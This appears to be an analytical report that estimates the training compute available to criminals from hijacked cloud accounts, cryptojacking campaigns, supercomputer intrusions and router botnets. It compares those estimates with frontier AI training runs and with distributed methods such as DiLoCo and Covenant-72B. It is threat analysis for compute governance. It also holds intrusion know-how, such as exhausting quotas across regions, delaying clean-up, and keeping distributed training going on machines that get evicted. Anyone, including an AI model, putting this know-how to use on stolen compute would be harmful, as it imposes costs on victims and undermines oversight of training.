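In 2023, Microsoft described how intruders were taking over its customers' cloud accounts, probably with leaked passwords in most cases. The victims incurred more than $300,000 in fees for machines they hadn't started. Microsoft treats the abuse of free trials separately.

The intruders preferred machines with GPUs, above all NVIDIA's T4, V100 and A100. If they spent all the money on A100s at $3.50 an hour, the middle of the range that Oligo Security gave, the conversion is:

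$300,000 ÷ $3.50 per GPU-hour ≈ 86,000 GPU-hours ≈ 3.9×10^22 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the compute needed to train the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The choice of card changes the result by at most a factor of three, as the table shows for typical list prices.

| Card | Assumed price per hour | GPU-hours for $300,000 | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
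| T4 | $0.53 | 566,000 | 5.3×10^22 |
| V100 | $3.06 | 98,000 | 1.8×10^22 |
| A100 | $3.50 | 86,000 | 3.9×10^22 |
| H100 | $12.29 | 24,400 | 3.5×10^22 |

A bill shows how many GPU-hours were used, but not how many GPUs. The same $300,000 pays for about 120 A100s for a month or 1,200 for three days. The shorter period may be more realistic, since Open Source Watch, a newsletter that draws on a 2022 Google report, puts the cost of a single attack at hundreds of thousands of dollars within days.

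Microsoft's wording also leaves it unclear whether the $300,000 was one organisation's bill or the combined total for several. Hackfest's *Cryptojacking* (2023), a summary of a conference talk about the same research, refers to "millions of dollars" of abused cloud computing across many victims. Five million dollars of A100 time would provide 6.4×10^23 FLOP. At this price, an intruder would have to run up a bill of $78 million to reach 10^25 FLOP.

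The $4.5 million loss comes from a Ukrainian case. Antoniuk reports in *Ukrainian police arrest hacker who used hosting firm's servers to mine cryptocurrency* that a 35-year-old man from Poltava allegedly broke into more than 5,000 customer accounts at an international hosting company and mined cryptocurrency on virtual machines there. Police announced the arrest in June 2025. The loss averages about $900 an account, so individual accounts may not have attracted much attention.

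On A100s, $4.5 million would have bought 1.3 million GPU-hours, which gives the 5.8×10^23 FLOP above. But the company rents out servers for websites, and most such servers have no GPU. An ordinary machine with eight virtual CPUs rents for $0.34 an hour, and about 480 of them match the compute of one H100. Spent on these machines, the same money would have bought only 4×10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth as much. The loss may also include costs other than computing time. ITC.ua notes that police didn't disclose how much the man earned, so the figure can't be checked against his mining income.

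### Fourteen thousand machines on paper

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a mining campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The intruders logged in with stolen credentials and had miners running within ten minutes.

The intruders set up 14 auto scaling groups, which automatically keep a set number of machines running. Each group had a target of 20 machines, or 280 in total, and a maximum of 999, or almost 14,000 in total. The maximums are only numbers that the intruders entered in a settings file.

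Some of the groups were for GPU machines and the rest for ordinary ones, but AWS doesn't say how many were of each kind. If half were GPU groups and all of them met their targets, the intruders had 140 GPU machines. These would equal about nine H100s if each had one T4, or about 350 if each had eight A100s, the largest machine type listed. Few accounts would have allowed 140 of the largest machines, because customers normally need Amazon's approval before they can rent many of them.

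All the GPU groups used spot machines, which are spare capacity that Amazon rents out cheaply and can take back with two minutes' notice. A miner loses almost nothing when Amazon takes back a machine, but a training run on many machines has to stop and go back to its last saved copy.

The intruders also mined on CPUs. In some attacks they created more than 50 clusters for containers (packaged programs that run in isolation). The settings AWS published specified ten copies of the miner per cluster, with 16 virtual CPUs per copy. If Amazon supplied all of them, 50 clusters would have had 8,000 virtual CPUs, with about as much training compute as two H100s.

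The container with the miner had more than 100,000 downloads from a public software library. There could be far fewer victims than downloads, because a machine may download the same container every time it starts a job. AWS doesn't give the number of victims or the total bill, so nobody outside the company can work out how much compute the whole campaign took.

### From mining income to a cloud bill

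When there is no bill, the criminals' earnings may offer a way to estimate one. Sysdig (2022) reported that a group called TeamTNT mined $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency and cost its victims $430,000, or about $53 per dollar mined. If that ratio held for other groups, multiplying their mining income by 53 would give the value of the computing time they took.

The ratio is based on Sysdig's own mining tests, not on any victim's actual bill. Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, explains that Sysdig's researchers traced about 40 Monero coins to ten of TeamTNT's wallets and valued them at the price of around April 2022. They then mined Monero themselves on several types of Amazon machine, at a median cost of about $11,000 a coin, or roughly $430,000 for 40 coins. TeamTNT often broke into servers that were already running, so many owners may have paid nothing extra. This doesn't matter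 much for a FLOP estimate, which depends on the price of the computing time.

The type of mining hardware affects the estimate far more. Sysdig measured the cost of mining Monero on CPUs, because most cloud machines have no GPU. On ordinary machines with eight virtual CPUs, $430,000 buys about 3.8×10^21 FLOP. Assuming the money was spent on A100s would give 5.5×10^22 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of almost fifteen.

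Lang also mentions a claim that TeamTNT broke into more than 10,000 machines in one campaign. If they were ordinary eight-CPU machines, $430,000 would pay for about five days on each. The average time per machine may have been longer, because the known wallets probably hold only part of the group's income. TeamTNT used software that hid its wallet addresses from the machines it hijacked.

The ratio also depends on the coin's price. If Monero had been worth twice as much in April 2022, the cost per dollar mined would have been about $27 for the same amount of computing. The ratio varies even more for GPU mining. GPU owners could earn good money mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, until it stopped using miners in September 2022 and the income from the same cards collapsed.

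If researchers know a GPU fleet's mining speed, they can estimate its compute without relying on prices. Microsoft lists speeds for mining EthereumPoW, an offshoot of Ethereum that kept its miners. A T4 makes 25.1 million attempts per second at the mining puzzle, a V100 makes 89.5 million and an A100 makes 175 million. Dividing each card's peak 16-bit speed by its mining speed gives 1.4 to 2.6 trillion FLOP/s for each million attempts per second, so an estimate would be off by less than a factor of two even if researchers guessed the wrong one of these cards. Reports on large thefts usually give the mining income but not the speed.

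### A million virtual computers

On 9 January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts. Europol (2024), the EU's police agency, said he had mined more than $2 million worth. The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware* reports that he started in 2021 and, according to the police, broke into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies.

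The Ukrainian police claimed that he used more than a million virtual computers. That claim made the case famous, but it doesn't appear in Europol's announcement. If a million machines with eight virtual CPUs each had run for two years, they could have performed about 5×10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But renting them would have cost about $6 billion. A theft of that size from one company is implausible, because he earned only $2 million and the company was still in business to complain to Europol.

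The police statement quoted by The Hacker News (2024) says the man "created" the machines, which suggests a cumulative count. A virtual machine is a share of a real server that software treats as a separate computer. A program can create one in seconds, delete it and create another, repeatedly. In 2024, Sysdig described a different group that started more than 500 machines every 20 seconds from one stolen account. At that rate, creating a million would take about 11 hours. That group sought a cryptocurrency that pays for bandwidth and storage, so its machines could be tiny.

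A million machines spread over 1,500 accounts and two years is less than one new machine per account per day. The number running at once depends on how long each one lasted, which the police didn't say.

The mining income allows a rough guess. At Sysdig's ratio, $2 million mined on CPUs corresponds to about $106 million of computing time:

$106 million ÷ $0.34 per machine-hour ≈ 312 million machine-hours

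Divided among a million machines, that is 13 days each. On average, about 17,800 machines would have been running at a time, together providing as much training compute as 37 H100s. Over two years they could have performed 9×10^23 FLOP. This is a guess based on a ratio from another group's mining, but the income, the machine count and the two years are plausible together if the machines were ordinary ones that lasted a couple of weeks.

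The police didn't name the cryptocurrency, so the man may have used GPUs. If he mined Ethereum on A100s and earned five cents a day for each million attempts per second, a plausible rate for part of that period, each A100 would have earned $8.75 a day. Earning $2 million would then have taken 5.5 million GPU-hours, or 2.5×10^24 FLOP. At two cents, the total rises to 6×10^24 FLOP. Both totals are below 10^25 FLOP, and this scenario seems unlikely because the accounts were small and probably had no permission to rent GPUs.

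| Case | Known amount | FLOP if all on CPUs | FLOP if all on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's customers | $300,000 billed | 2.6×10^21 | 3.9×10^22 |
| TeamTNT | $8,100 mined | 3.8×10^21 | Mined on CPUs |
| Hosting company, 2025 | $4.5 million lost | 4×10^22 | 5.8×10^23 |
| Mykolaiv | $2 million mined | 9×10^23 | 2.5×10^24 |

The evidence favours the last column for Microsoft's customers and the CPU column for the other three.

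### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders broke into several supercomputers owned by European universities and research centres within days of each other. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, a report on the technology site ZDNet, lists the machines that went offline, including ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh; Hawk in Stuttgart and four smaller clusters in south-western Germany; JUWELS and JURECA in Jülich; and Taurus in Dresden. A Swiss centre cut off outside access to its machines.

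It isn't clear how many of these ran a miner. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported two incidents in which intruders targeted academic data centres to mine on CPUs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A security firm found that malware samples from some of the incidents mined Monero. But EGI (2020) itself wrote only that mining malware had affected the facilities "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh denied that mining was involved at ARCHER, according to a corrected version of The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

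The best account of the timing comes from James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to an intrusion into Balena, a small supercomputer. His slides, *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), date the attack to 3–15 May. The university received the first warning on the evening of 11 May, and the team took Balena offline on the afternoon of 13 May, so the intruders had at most about ten days of use. Balena returned to service on 22 May. The team found traces of preparation but no proof that the intruders had taken anything. Davenport and some of his colleagues doubted that mining was the real purpose and thought it might have been camouflage.

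Balena had 3,000 processor cores. By NVIDIA's comparison of its chips with Intel's, one H100 equals about 1,900 cores, so Balena had less training compute than two H100s. In ten days it could have performed about 5×10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute needed to train the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model.

ARCHER and JUWELS were much larger, with about 120,000 cores each according to Davenport. Each machine's cores equal about 63 H100s, though ARCHER's processors dated from 2013 and were considerably slower than those in NVIDIA's comparison. If intruders had used every core of one machine for ten days, they could have performed 2.2×10^22 FLOP. Nobody has published evidence that they did this.

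None of the centres published what share of a machine the miners used, but it must have been well below 100%. The miner ran only at night in two of the incidents, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Mining for ten hours a night would cut the total for a 120,000-core machine to 9×10^21 FLOP. Supercomputers also run jobs from a queue that is usually full of researchers' work, so few cores are idle for an intruder to use. The Edinburgh team first reported a break-in on ARCHER's login nodes, the few machines through which users reach the rest, and control of these doesn't necessarily give control of the whole system. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, also notes that cryptojackers usually limit their CPU use.

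Many academic supercomputers have added large numbers of GPUs since 2020, so a similar break-in today could reach far more training compute. The intruder would still have to contend with the job queue and other users.

### How long the access lasts

Starting machines on a stolen account is quick. It took ten minutes in the AWS campaign, and Microsoft describes an intruder who spent three hours starting GPU machines under several hijacked subscriptions, moving from one cloud region to the next. Intruders have reason to hurry because every machine adds to a bill that the owner may check at any time.

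An intruder's first obstacle is usually the quota, the cap a cloud company sets on how many machines of each type a customer can run. The intruders in the AWS campaign looked up the quotas before starting anything, then used them up. The intruders Microsoft described often hit this limit in one region after another. Because quotas apply separately to each region, an intruder who wants many GPUs ends up with small groups of them in data centres far apart, which suits mining much better than training.

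Some intruders request a higher quota. Microsoft found quota increases up to a month before the machines appeared, so intruders can have unnoticed access to an account for weeks before they use any compute. Requesting an increase risks detection, because increases undergo review and some require a support ticket. A sudden request for GPUs from a customer who has never used one is also among the first signs Microsoft's investigators look for.

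Once the machines are running, their cost reveals the theft. A thousand A100s at $3.50 an hour each cost $84,000 a day. A billing alert normally warns the owner without stopping the machines, so if it arrives over a weekend, it may go unread until the bill is well into six figures. Thieves who steal paid access to hosted AI models can spend as fast, and Sysdig reported one case of $30,000 in three hours, but they get only the models' answers and no control of the GPUs. The intruders in the AWS campaign tried to gain time by changing a setting that owners had to change back before they could delete the machines. That can defeat an automatic clean-up, but it probably delays a person who knows the system by only minutes.

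Cloud companies rarely publish how long stolen machines ran before someone shut them down. The Mykolaiv operation lasted at least two years, and the arrest came a full year after the cloud company first contacted Europol in January 2023. But the criminal had 1,500 accounts, so he could lose some every week and carry on with the others. His income implies about 13 days per machine, which may be closer to how long a thief can expect to keep one, though that estimate is weak.

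Victims can also end a theft by turning everything off, as Bath did. St Francis Xavier University in Canada went further in November 2018 and disabled all its network systems to stop a mining attack, according to CERT-EU. A company whose products run in the same cloud account can't do that as easily, so its intruders may last longer. The intruders would need more than 7,000 A100s to perform 10^24 FLOP within 13 days, which would cost the owner about $600,000 a day.

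## Has a hijacked fleet ever trained a model, and could scattered machines do it?

There is no confirmed case of intruders training an AI model on a hijacked fleet. The closest known attempt involved a single machine with eight A100s, which the intruder shut down after five minutes. But scattered machines can train a useful model together, as paid participants did with the language model Covenant-72B. The main drawback is lower efficiency. Rahman estimates that a fleet spread over 625 sites would get only about 15% as much useful training out of its chips as one data centre would.

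### What intruders did with the machines

Intruders in the campaigns described so far mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and data, relayed other people's traffic or attacked websites. Researchers recognise mining easily, because a miner has to contain the address of a pool. A training job would be harder to spot, because a Python program that keeps the GPUs busy on an AI server looks like the owner's own work. The lack of reports of hijacked training is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than a lack of mining reports would be for mining.

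Criminals also have little reason to train a model. They can download a capable one for free, and they can earn money from the first hour by mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked GPU. If they want a better model, they can steal access to a commercial service.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a break-in at an Amazon cloud account on 28 November 2025. The intruder used the account to query nine hosted models, including four versions of Claude, and then apparently prepared to train a model. Five attempts to start a machine with eight H100s failed because Amazon had none free, so the intruder settled for one with eight A100s at $32.77 an hour.

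A setup script that the intruder stored in the victim's account was clearly for training a model. It installed training software, looked for a saved model to continue from and ended with a command to train "transformer-12b", presumably a model with 12 billion parameters. But the script was supposed to fetch the training program from an online repository that doesn't exist, so the job probably couldn't have started. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the script and made up the address. They don't know whether the intruder wanted to train a model or sell access to the machine, or why the machine ran for only five minutes.

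Eight A100s could have performed about 3×10^17 FLOP in five minutes and 2.6×10^21 in a month, the latter being enough to train a model of that size on about 36 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 400 times as many tokens.

### The 7777 botnet

In June 2026, a trade site claimed that the 7777 botnet had been used to train AI, citing the technology news site The Register. No such Register article has turned up, so the claim is unverified. Published research on the botnet makes it very unlikely.

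MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity* (2025) describes a network of hijacked home and small-office routers, at first mostly TP-Link and later also Asus. Several China-linked groups used it to guess passwords, making only one attempt in 24 hours to avoid detection. The entry dates the last sighting to August 2025, ten months before the trade site's claim. Team Cymru's *Botnet 7777* is less certain about who was responsible, and notes that low-confidence attributions have pointed to both criminals and states.

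Bitsight's *7777 Botnet* reports about 16,000 infected devices. If each could perform ten billion floating-point operations per second, more than most home routers can manage, together they would have about a sixth of the peak speed of one H100. Most home routers also have less than a gigabyte of memory, far too little to train a useful language model.

The trade site may have confused two botnets, though this is only a guess. In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs reported the return of JDY, another China-linked network of routers and similar devices. It had grown from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500. Its operators used it to search the internet for vulnerable systems, especially those of the US military.

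Router botnets are useful for their internet addresses, because an attack that comes through an ordinary household's connection is hard to block or trace. Since December 2023, the US government has disrupted three botnets used for Chinese state espionage, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Their operators needed thousands of inconspicuous connections, and weak processors were enough for that.

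### Why training is harder to scatter than mining

A miner's attempts don't depend on one another. A thousand hijacked machines can each try different solutions to the puzzle, and if one disappears, the other 999 carry on. Each machine sends the pool only a few short messages.

Training is a sequence of steps, and each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. In the usual method for training on many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the machines average the adjustments they calculated, so the copies stay identical. No machine can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

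The amount of data makes this impractical over the internet. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, so one set of adjustments in 16-bit numbers takes about 145 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can carry that in three seconds, but a 100-megabit connection would need more than three hours. Covenant-72B's participants took about 40 seconds to compute each step, so with the ordinary method on 100-megabit links, their GPUs would have been idle more than 99% of the time.

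### Training alone, then averaging

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way around most of this with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. The sites exchange results only once every few dozen or few hundred steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which shows how far training moved each parameter and in which direction.
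4. The sites send each other these differences and average them.
5. A second adjustment procedure applies the average to the starting copy, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. All the sites begin the next round from the result.

According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, using momentum in the last step gives a much better model than simply averaging the parameters.

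If the sites train alone for 30 steps between exchanges, they send a thirtieth of the data, but they still send it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic. It divides the model into fragments, exchanges one at a time and lets the sites keep training while the data travels.

When sites train separately, each copy of the model is trained on different text, so the copies drift apart, and averaging several good models doesn't always produce a good one. The longer the sites go without an exchange, and the more sites there are, the more computing is wasted.

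### Covenant-72B

The largest published run of this kind as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which took 4.8×10^23 FLOP according to Rahman. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight B200s, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, could join or leave at any time. At least 70 participants contributed, averaging about 17 per round, and a cryptocurrency scheme paid them for useful work.

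Even with DiLoCo, 145 gigabytes per round would have been too much, so the developers compressed the differences with SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes. Each site sends only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saves the remainder to add to the next round. This makes the data 146 times smaller than uncompressed 32-bit numbers.

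The finished model is about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did somewhat worse on several other tests. Meta trained its model on almost twice as many tokens. Training on scattered machines therefore didn't ruin the model, although the comparison is rough because the training data differed.

The participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time, and Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on links of no more than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. Those figures are hard to reconcile. The compression settings imply that each participant sent about two gigabytes per round, which would take almost two and a half minutes at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the contributions of 19 others would take ten minutes at 500. Links eight times as fast would roughly fit the 70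 seconds, so the speeds may have been in megabytes per second. At the reported speeds, the GPUs would have been computing for at most two-thirds of the time, instead of the reported 94.5%.

The 94.5% utilisation also isn't a share of peak speed. The number of tokens each participant processed in 20 minutes implies about 24% of the B200's 16-bit peak, well below the conventional 40%. Some of the gap may come from faster participants waiting for the fixed 20 minutes to end.

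The fleet that trained Covenant-72B was modest in raw speed. Its seventeen participants had eight B200s each, or about 300 H100-equivalents in total, within the 190 to 470 estimated for the first ShadowRay campaign. But Covenant-72B's GPUs were grouped at about 17 sites with roughly 1,500 gigabytes of GPU memory each, and the participants kept them running because they wanted to be paid. The ShadowRay intruders had perhaps 300 clusters with a few workstation cards each, and the clusters' owners could remove them.

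### Rahman's model of the losses

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to know whether a developer could escape regulation by splitting a large cluster into many small ones. The paper contains a model that estimates how much useful training the scattered hardware would do. It multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor, η (eta), which is the product of several losses:

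η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the loss from each site training alone for H steps at a time. It is about 0.91 for a model with 250 billion parameters and 50 steps. The second, η_comp, accounts for a 1% loss from compression, a figure based on Covenant-72B. The third, η_rep, accounts for the loss from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and has the largest effect in most of the results. This loss is greater with more sites and with smaller models. If the model is too big for one site, a fourth factor accounts for the loss from splitting it across several.

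Every case in this table assumes an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, slower than the average American household's, and a training run of up to 740 days. The GH200 is an NVIDIA chip about as fast as an H100, with more memory.

| Sites | Chips per site | η | Useful FLOP in 740 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 H100s | 0.80 | 1.3×10^24 |
| 7 | 16 GH200s | 0.60 | 3.4×10^24 |
| 34 | 16 GH200s | 0.37 | 1.0×10^25 |
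| 101 | 16 GH200s | 0.26 | 2.1×10^25 |
| 625 | 50 A100s | 0.15 | 3.8×10^25 |
| 2,880 | 16 H100s | 0.42 | 6.6×10^25 |

Two sites with 32 H100s in total are enough for 10^24 FLOP, and 34 sites with 544 GH200s in total are enough for 10^25. Extra sites help less and less. Going from 7 sites to 34 takes almost five times as much hardware but gives only three times as much useful compute.

The η that makes the last row look like an exception is misleading, because it applies only to operations the chips perform and doesn't include time lost to waiting. Each copy of the model is split across two sites, which halves the number of copies and so reduces the drift, but the two halves have to exchange data constantly over a slow link. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit format, 46,080 H100s could perform about 15 times as many operations in 740 days as the table's total implies, so they presumably spend most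 of their time waiting.

Rahman models a rich developer who buys the chips, chooses where to put them and runs them for two years. The hardware for the 34 sites would cost about $31 million. The 740-day limit is the longest sensible run under an international treaty that slows AI progress. At the current rate of progress, Rahman's formula gives a limit of about four and a half months.

The large cases are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the model's main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extended them by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. Covenant-72B gives some reason to think the results aren't too optimistic, because it tolerated nine times as much compression as Rahman originally assumed. But it used about 20 copies, so it is barely a test of runs with hundreds.

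### Applying the model to stolen machines

A hijacked fleet would have less time than Rahman's developer and would have to share its chips with their owners. The longest access reported for the first ShadowRay campaign was seven months, or 213 days, and the group behind ShadowRay 2.0 often took only 60% of a cluster. With those limits, the 34-site case shrinks to about a sixth:

10^25 FLOP × (213 ÷ 740) × 0.6 ≈ 1.7×10^24 FLOP

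Rahman's totals for the H100 and GH200 sites also assume training in the faster 8-bit format. The A100s and A6000s found in the ShadowRay campaigns don't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. At 16-bit speed, 34 sites with the equivalent of 16 H100s each would perform about 8.6×10^23 FLOP in seven months. The two-site total falls from 1.3×10^24 to about 2.2×10^23 FLOP even in the 8-bit format.

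Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant legal thresholds "by wide margins". For the 34-site case, that is true only of the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because six months of full use would give 2.5×10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

For the first ShadowRay campaign, reading the billion-dollar valuation as a year's rent for H100 servers gives 6.8×10^25 FLOP. Multiplying this by the η values for Rahman's largest cases, 0.15 to 0.42, leaves about 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP. The top of that range isn't realistic, because the 0.42 comes from the case in which the chips mostly wait. Three hundred clusters lie between Rahman's cases of 101 and 625 sites, which suggests an η of 0.15 to 0.26, or 1.0×10^25 to 1.8×10^25 FLOP. If the intruders used only 60% of each cluster, the range would be 6×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

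The estimate based on cluster counts was 1.4×10^24 to 3.4×10^24 FLOP, and the same values of η reduce it to between 2×10^23 and 9×10^23 FLOP. Even this is probably too high, because the clusters in that estimate could hold only small models, and the drift is worse for small models.

With faster links, the intruder would need fewer sites. According to Rahman, 16 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^25 FLOP at a gigabit per second, instead of the 34 sites, because they could average their copies every two steps. Servers in commercial data centres often have connections at least that fast, so the assumed 100 megabits may be too low for a fleet of cloud machines. At 30 megabits per second, the same target would take 168 sites with 50 A100s each.

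### Machines that disappear

Rahman assumes that every site finishes its work on time and none drops out. Owners of hijacked machines clean them up without warning, and rival intruders shut down each other's programs.

Newer methods cope well with this. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a central program waits until a minimum number of sites have sent results, then allows a short grace period if there is time to spare. It leaves out any site that hasn't sent results by then and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that falls behind receives the current parameters when it comes back.

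The Google team tested this by simulating chips that each failed once a year on average. When 2.4 million chips ran as one tightly linked system that could drop faulty parts, they did useful work only 40% of the time. Dividing them into 16 independent groups raised that to 86%. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

The simulation's rate of one failure per chip per year is one for every 8,760 GPU-hours. An intruder who loses an eight-GPU server after six weeks has almost the same rate, with one loss for about every 8,000 GPU-hours. If machines last 13 days each, as the Mykolaiv case suggests, losses would be about three and a half times as frequent as in the simulation. By comparison, Meta had one hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

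Unlike the simulated chips, however, which come back after a repair, an evicted intruder usually doesn't return, so the intruder would have to keep breaking into new machines to maintain the fleet. Copying a model the size of Covenant-72B to each new site would take a little over three hours at 100 megabits per second. That is only about 1% of a 13-day stay, so a steady supply of new machines could keep a run going. Evictions would reduce the compute mainly by leaving the intruder with fewer machines at any one time.

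### Mixed cards and small memory

Mixing different GPUs in one fleet is less of a problem than it might seem. A slow site can process less text in each round, and the weighting in Decoupled DiLoCo accounts for the difference. Rahman also cites earlier experiments in which different types of hardware trained one model together without making it worse.

Memory is a harder limit, because with DiLoCo every site needs room for the whole model. Rahman's cases imply roughly 14 to 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. Sixteen GH200s can hold a 160-billion-parameter model. A server with eight H100s could hold about 40 billion parameters, four A6000s about 12 billion, and one 80-gigabyte A100 about 5 billion.

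The operator would therefore have to choose between a small model that most sites can hold and a larger one that excludes many of them. A fleet like PoeLLM, with perhaps one GPU in some of its servers, could train only a very small model this way. Several sites could together hold one copy of a larger model, but they would then depend on each other at every step, so if one disappeared, the others would have to stop until the operator found a replacement.

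An operator can use a lot of compute on even a small model by training it on more text, but the returns diminish. Rahman estimates this loss separately from η. In the 34-site case, the loss reduces the 1.0×10^25 FLOP to the equivalent of 6.4×10^24 spent on a model of the best size. The 625-site case loses about two-thirds of its useful compute. Rahman considers the penalty too harsh for moderate amounts of extra text, because developers often choose small models to make them cheaper to run.

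### Traffic and control

Training produces far more network traffic than mining. With Covenant-72B's settings, each site would upload about 135 gigabytes and download about 2.6 terabytes a day. A company that serves a popular model to customers might not notice the extra traffic, but a small laboratory probably would.

Rahman argues that monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to catch scattered training, since a site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can disguise the pattern. That argument is about a government watching from outside while the machines' owner cooperates with the training. The owner of a hijacked machine can see which program is sending the data, and may also get a bill for the traffic.

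The sites also need somewhere to exchange their results. Covenant-72B's participants used a commercial storage service, and Decoupled DiLoCo relies on its central program. An investigator who examined one hijacked machine could find the address where results are exchanged and ask the provider to shut it down. GitLab and GitHub shut down the accounts behind ShadowRay 2.0. A miner who loses a pool address can switch to another within minutes. A training operator could also move to another server if a recent copy of the model existed elsewhere, but would first have to regain contact with every site.

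Someone who controls a hijacked machine could also spoil the model by sending false results. Covenant-72B let strangers take part, so its developers tested on a small sample of text whether contributions improved the model, and limited how much any one participant could change it. A criminal could copy these checks, but would need trusted hardware to run them.

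## How far do the fleets fall short of a frontier run, and which smaller runs are within their range?

No hijacked fleet that researchers counted reaches 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, even on generous assumptions. These fleets fall short of Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP by a factor of at least 150, and usually many hundreds. One figure passes 10^25, but it comes from a valuation whose calculation nobody has published. Some smaller runs are within range. The first ShadowRay fleet might have matched the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 if it had been one stable cluster, but scattered across its real locations, it could at best have matched that of Llama 3 8B.

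### The fleets side by side

The "times short" columns show how many times more compute each fleet would have needed.

| Fleet | What was observed | Hardware and time assumed | FLOP | Times short of 10^25 | Times short of 10^26 | Times short of 5×10^26 | Evidence for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay, by value | Valuation of almost $1 billion | 9,300 H100s, 7 months | 6.8×10^25 | Passes it | 1.5 | 7 | Very weak |
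| First ShadowRay, by clusters | Hundreds of clusters, one with A6000s | 1,200 to 3,000 A6000s, 7 months | 1.4 to 3.4×10^24 | 3 to 7 | 30 to 70 | 150 to 360 | Weak |
| PoeLLM | Peak of about 800 active servers | 800 A100s, 6 months | 1.6×10^24 | 6 | 63 | 310 | Good for servers, poor for GPUs |
| Mykolaiv | $2 million mined | CPUs equal to 37 H100s, 2 years | 9×10^23 | 11 | 110 | 560 | Weak |
| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster | Over 1,000 nodes worth $3 to $4 million a year | 86 to 152 A100s, 1 year | 3.4 to 6×10^23 | 17 to 29 | 170 to 290 | 830 to 1,500 | Fair for value, poor for duration |
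| Hosting company, 2025 | $4.5 million lost | 1.3 million A100-hours | 5.8×10^23 | 17 | 170 | 860 | Fair for the loss, poor for GPUs |
| REF3364 | 3 GPU hosts | 24 H100s, 1 year | 3×10^23 | 33 | 330 | 1,700 | Good for hosts, poor for duration |
| Open WebUI | 45 infected servers | 45 A100s, 1 year | 1.8×10^23 | 56 | 560 | 2,800 | Good for servers, poor for GPUs |
| NadMesh | 16 active bots | 16 A100s, 1 year | 6.3×10^22 | 160 | 1,600 | 7,900 | Contradictory |
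| Microsoft's customers | $300,000 billed | 86,000 A100-hours | 3.9×10^22 | 260 | 2,600 | 13,000 | Good for the bill, fair for GPUs |
| ARCHER or JUWELS, 2020 | Break-in | All 120,000 cores, 10 days | 2.2×10^22 | 450 | 4,500 | 23,000 | No evidence of full use |

Most rows give upper limits on a fleet's compute, so the true gaps are probably wider. If only one PoeLLM server in ten had an A100, that fleet would fall short of Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 3,100. The Mykolaiv row is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low.

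The thousand-node cluster has the best-supported hardware value, because Oligo Security priced it from a breakdown of the machines. Even if all of that value was in A100s and the intruders kept them for a year, a frontier run would need 17 to 29 times as much compute as the cluster could supply.

Grok 4 also dates from 2025. If the largest run of mid-2026 was near 2.5×10^27 FLOP, as the growth trend suggests, every number in the 5×10^26 column should be five times larger.

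### The one figure above 10^25

The top row's figure of 6.8×10^25 FLOP rests on the assumption that Oligo Security's valuation of the fleet, almost a billion dollars, represents a year's rent for Amazon's most expensive GPU servers.

This figure would still be above 10^25 FLOP if any one of several assumptions were badly wrong. About 1,370 H100s could have reached that level in seven months, so the GPU count could be almost seven times too high. The total would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP if the GPUs were A6000s, and about the same if they were H100s but the intruders held them only for the 34 days between the first known miner and publication. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, it would be 1.7×10^25 FLOP.

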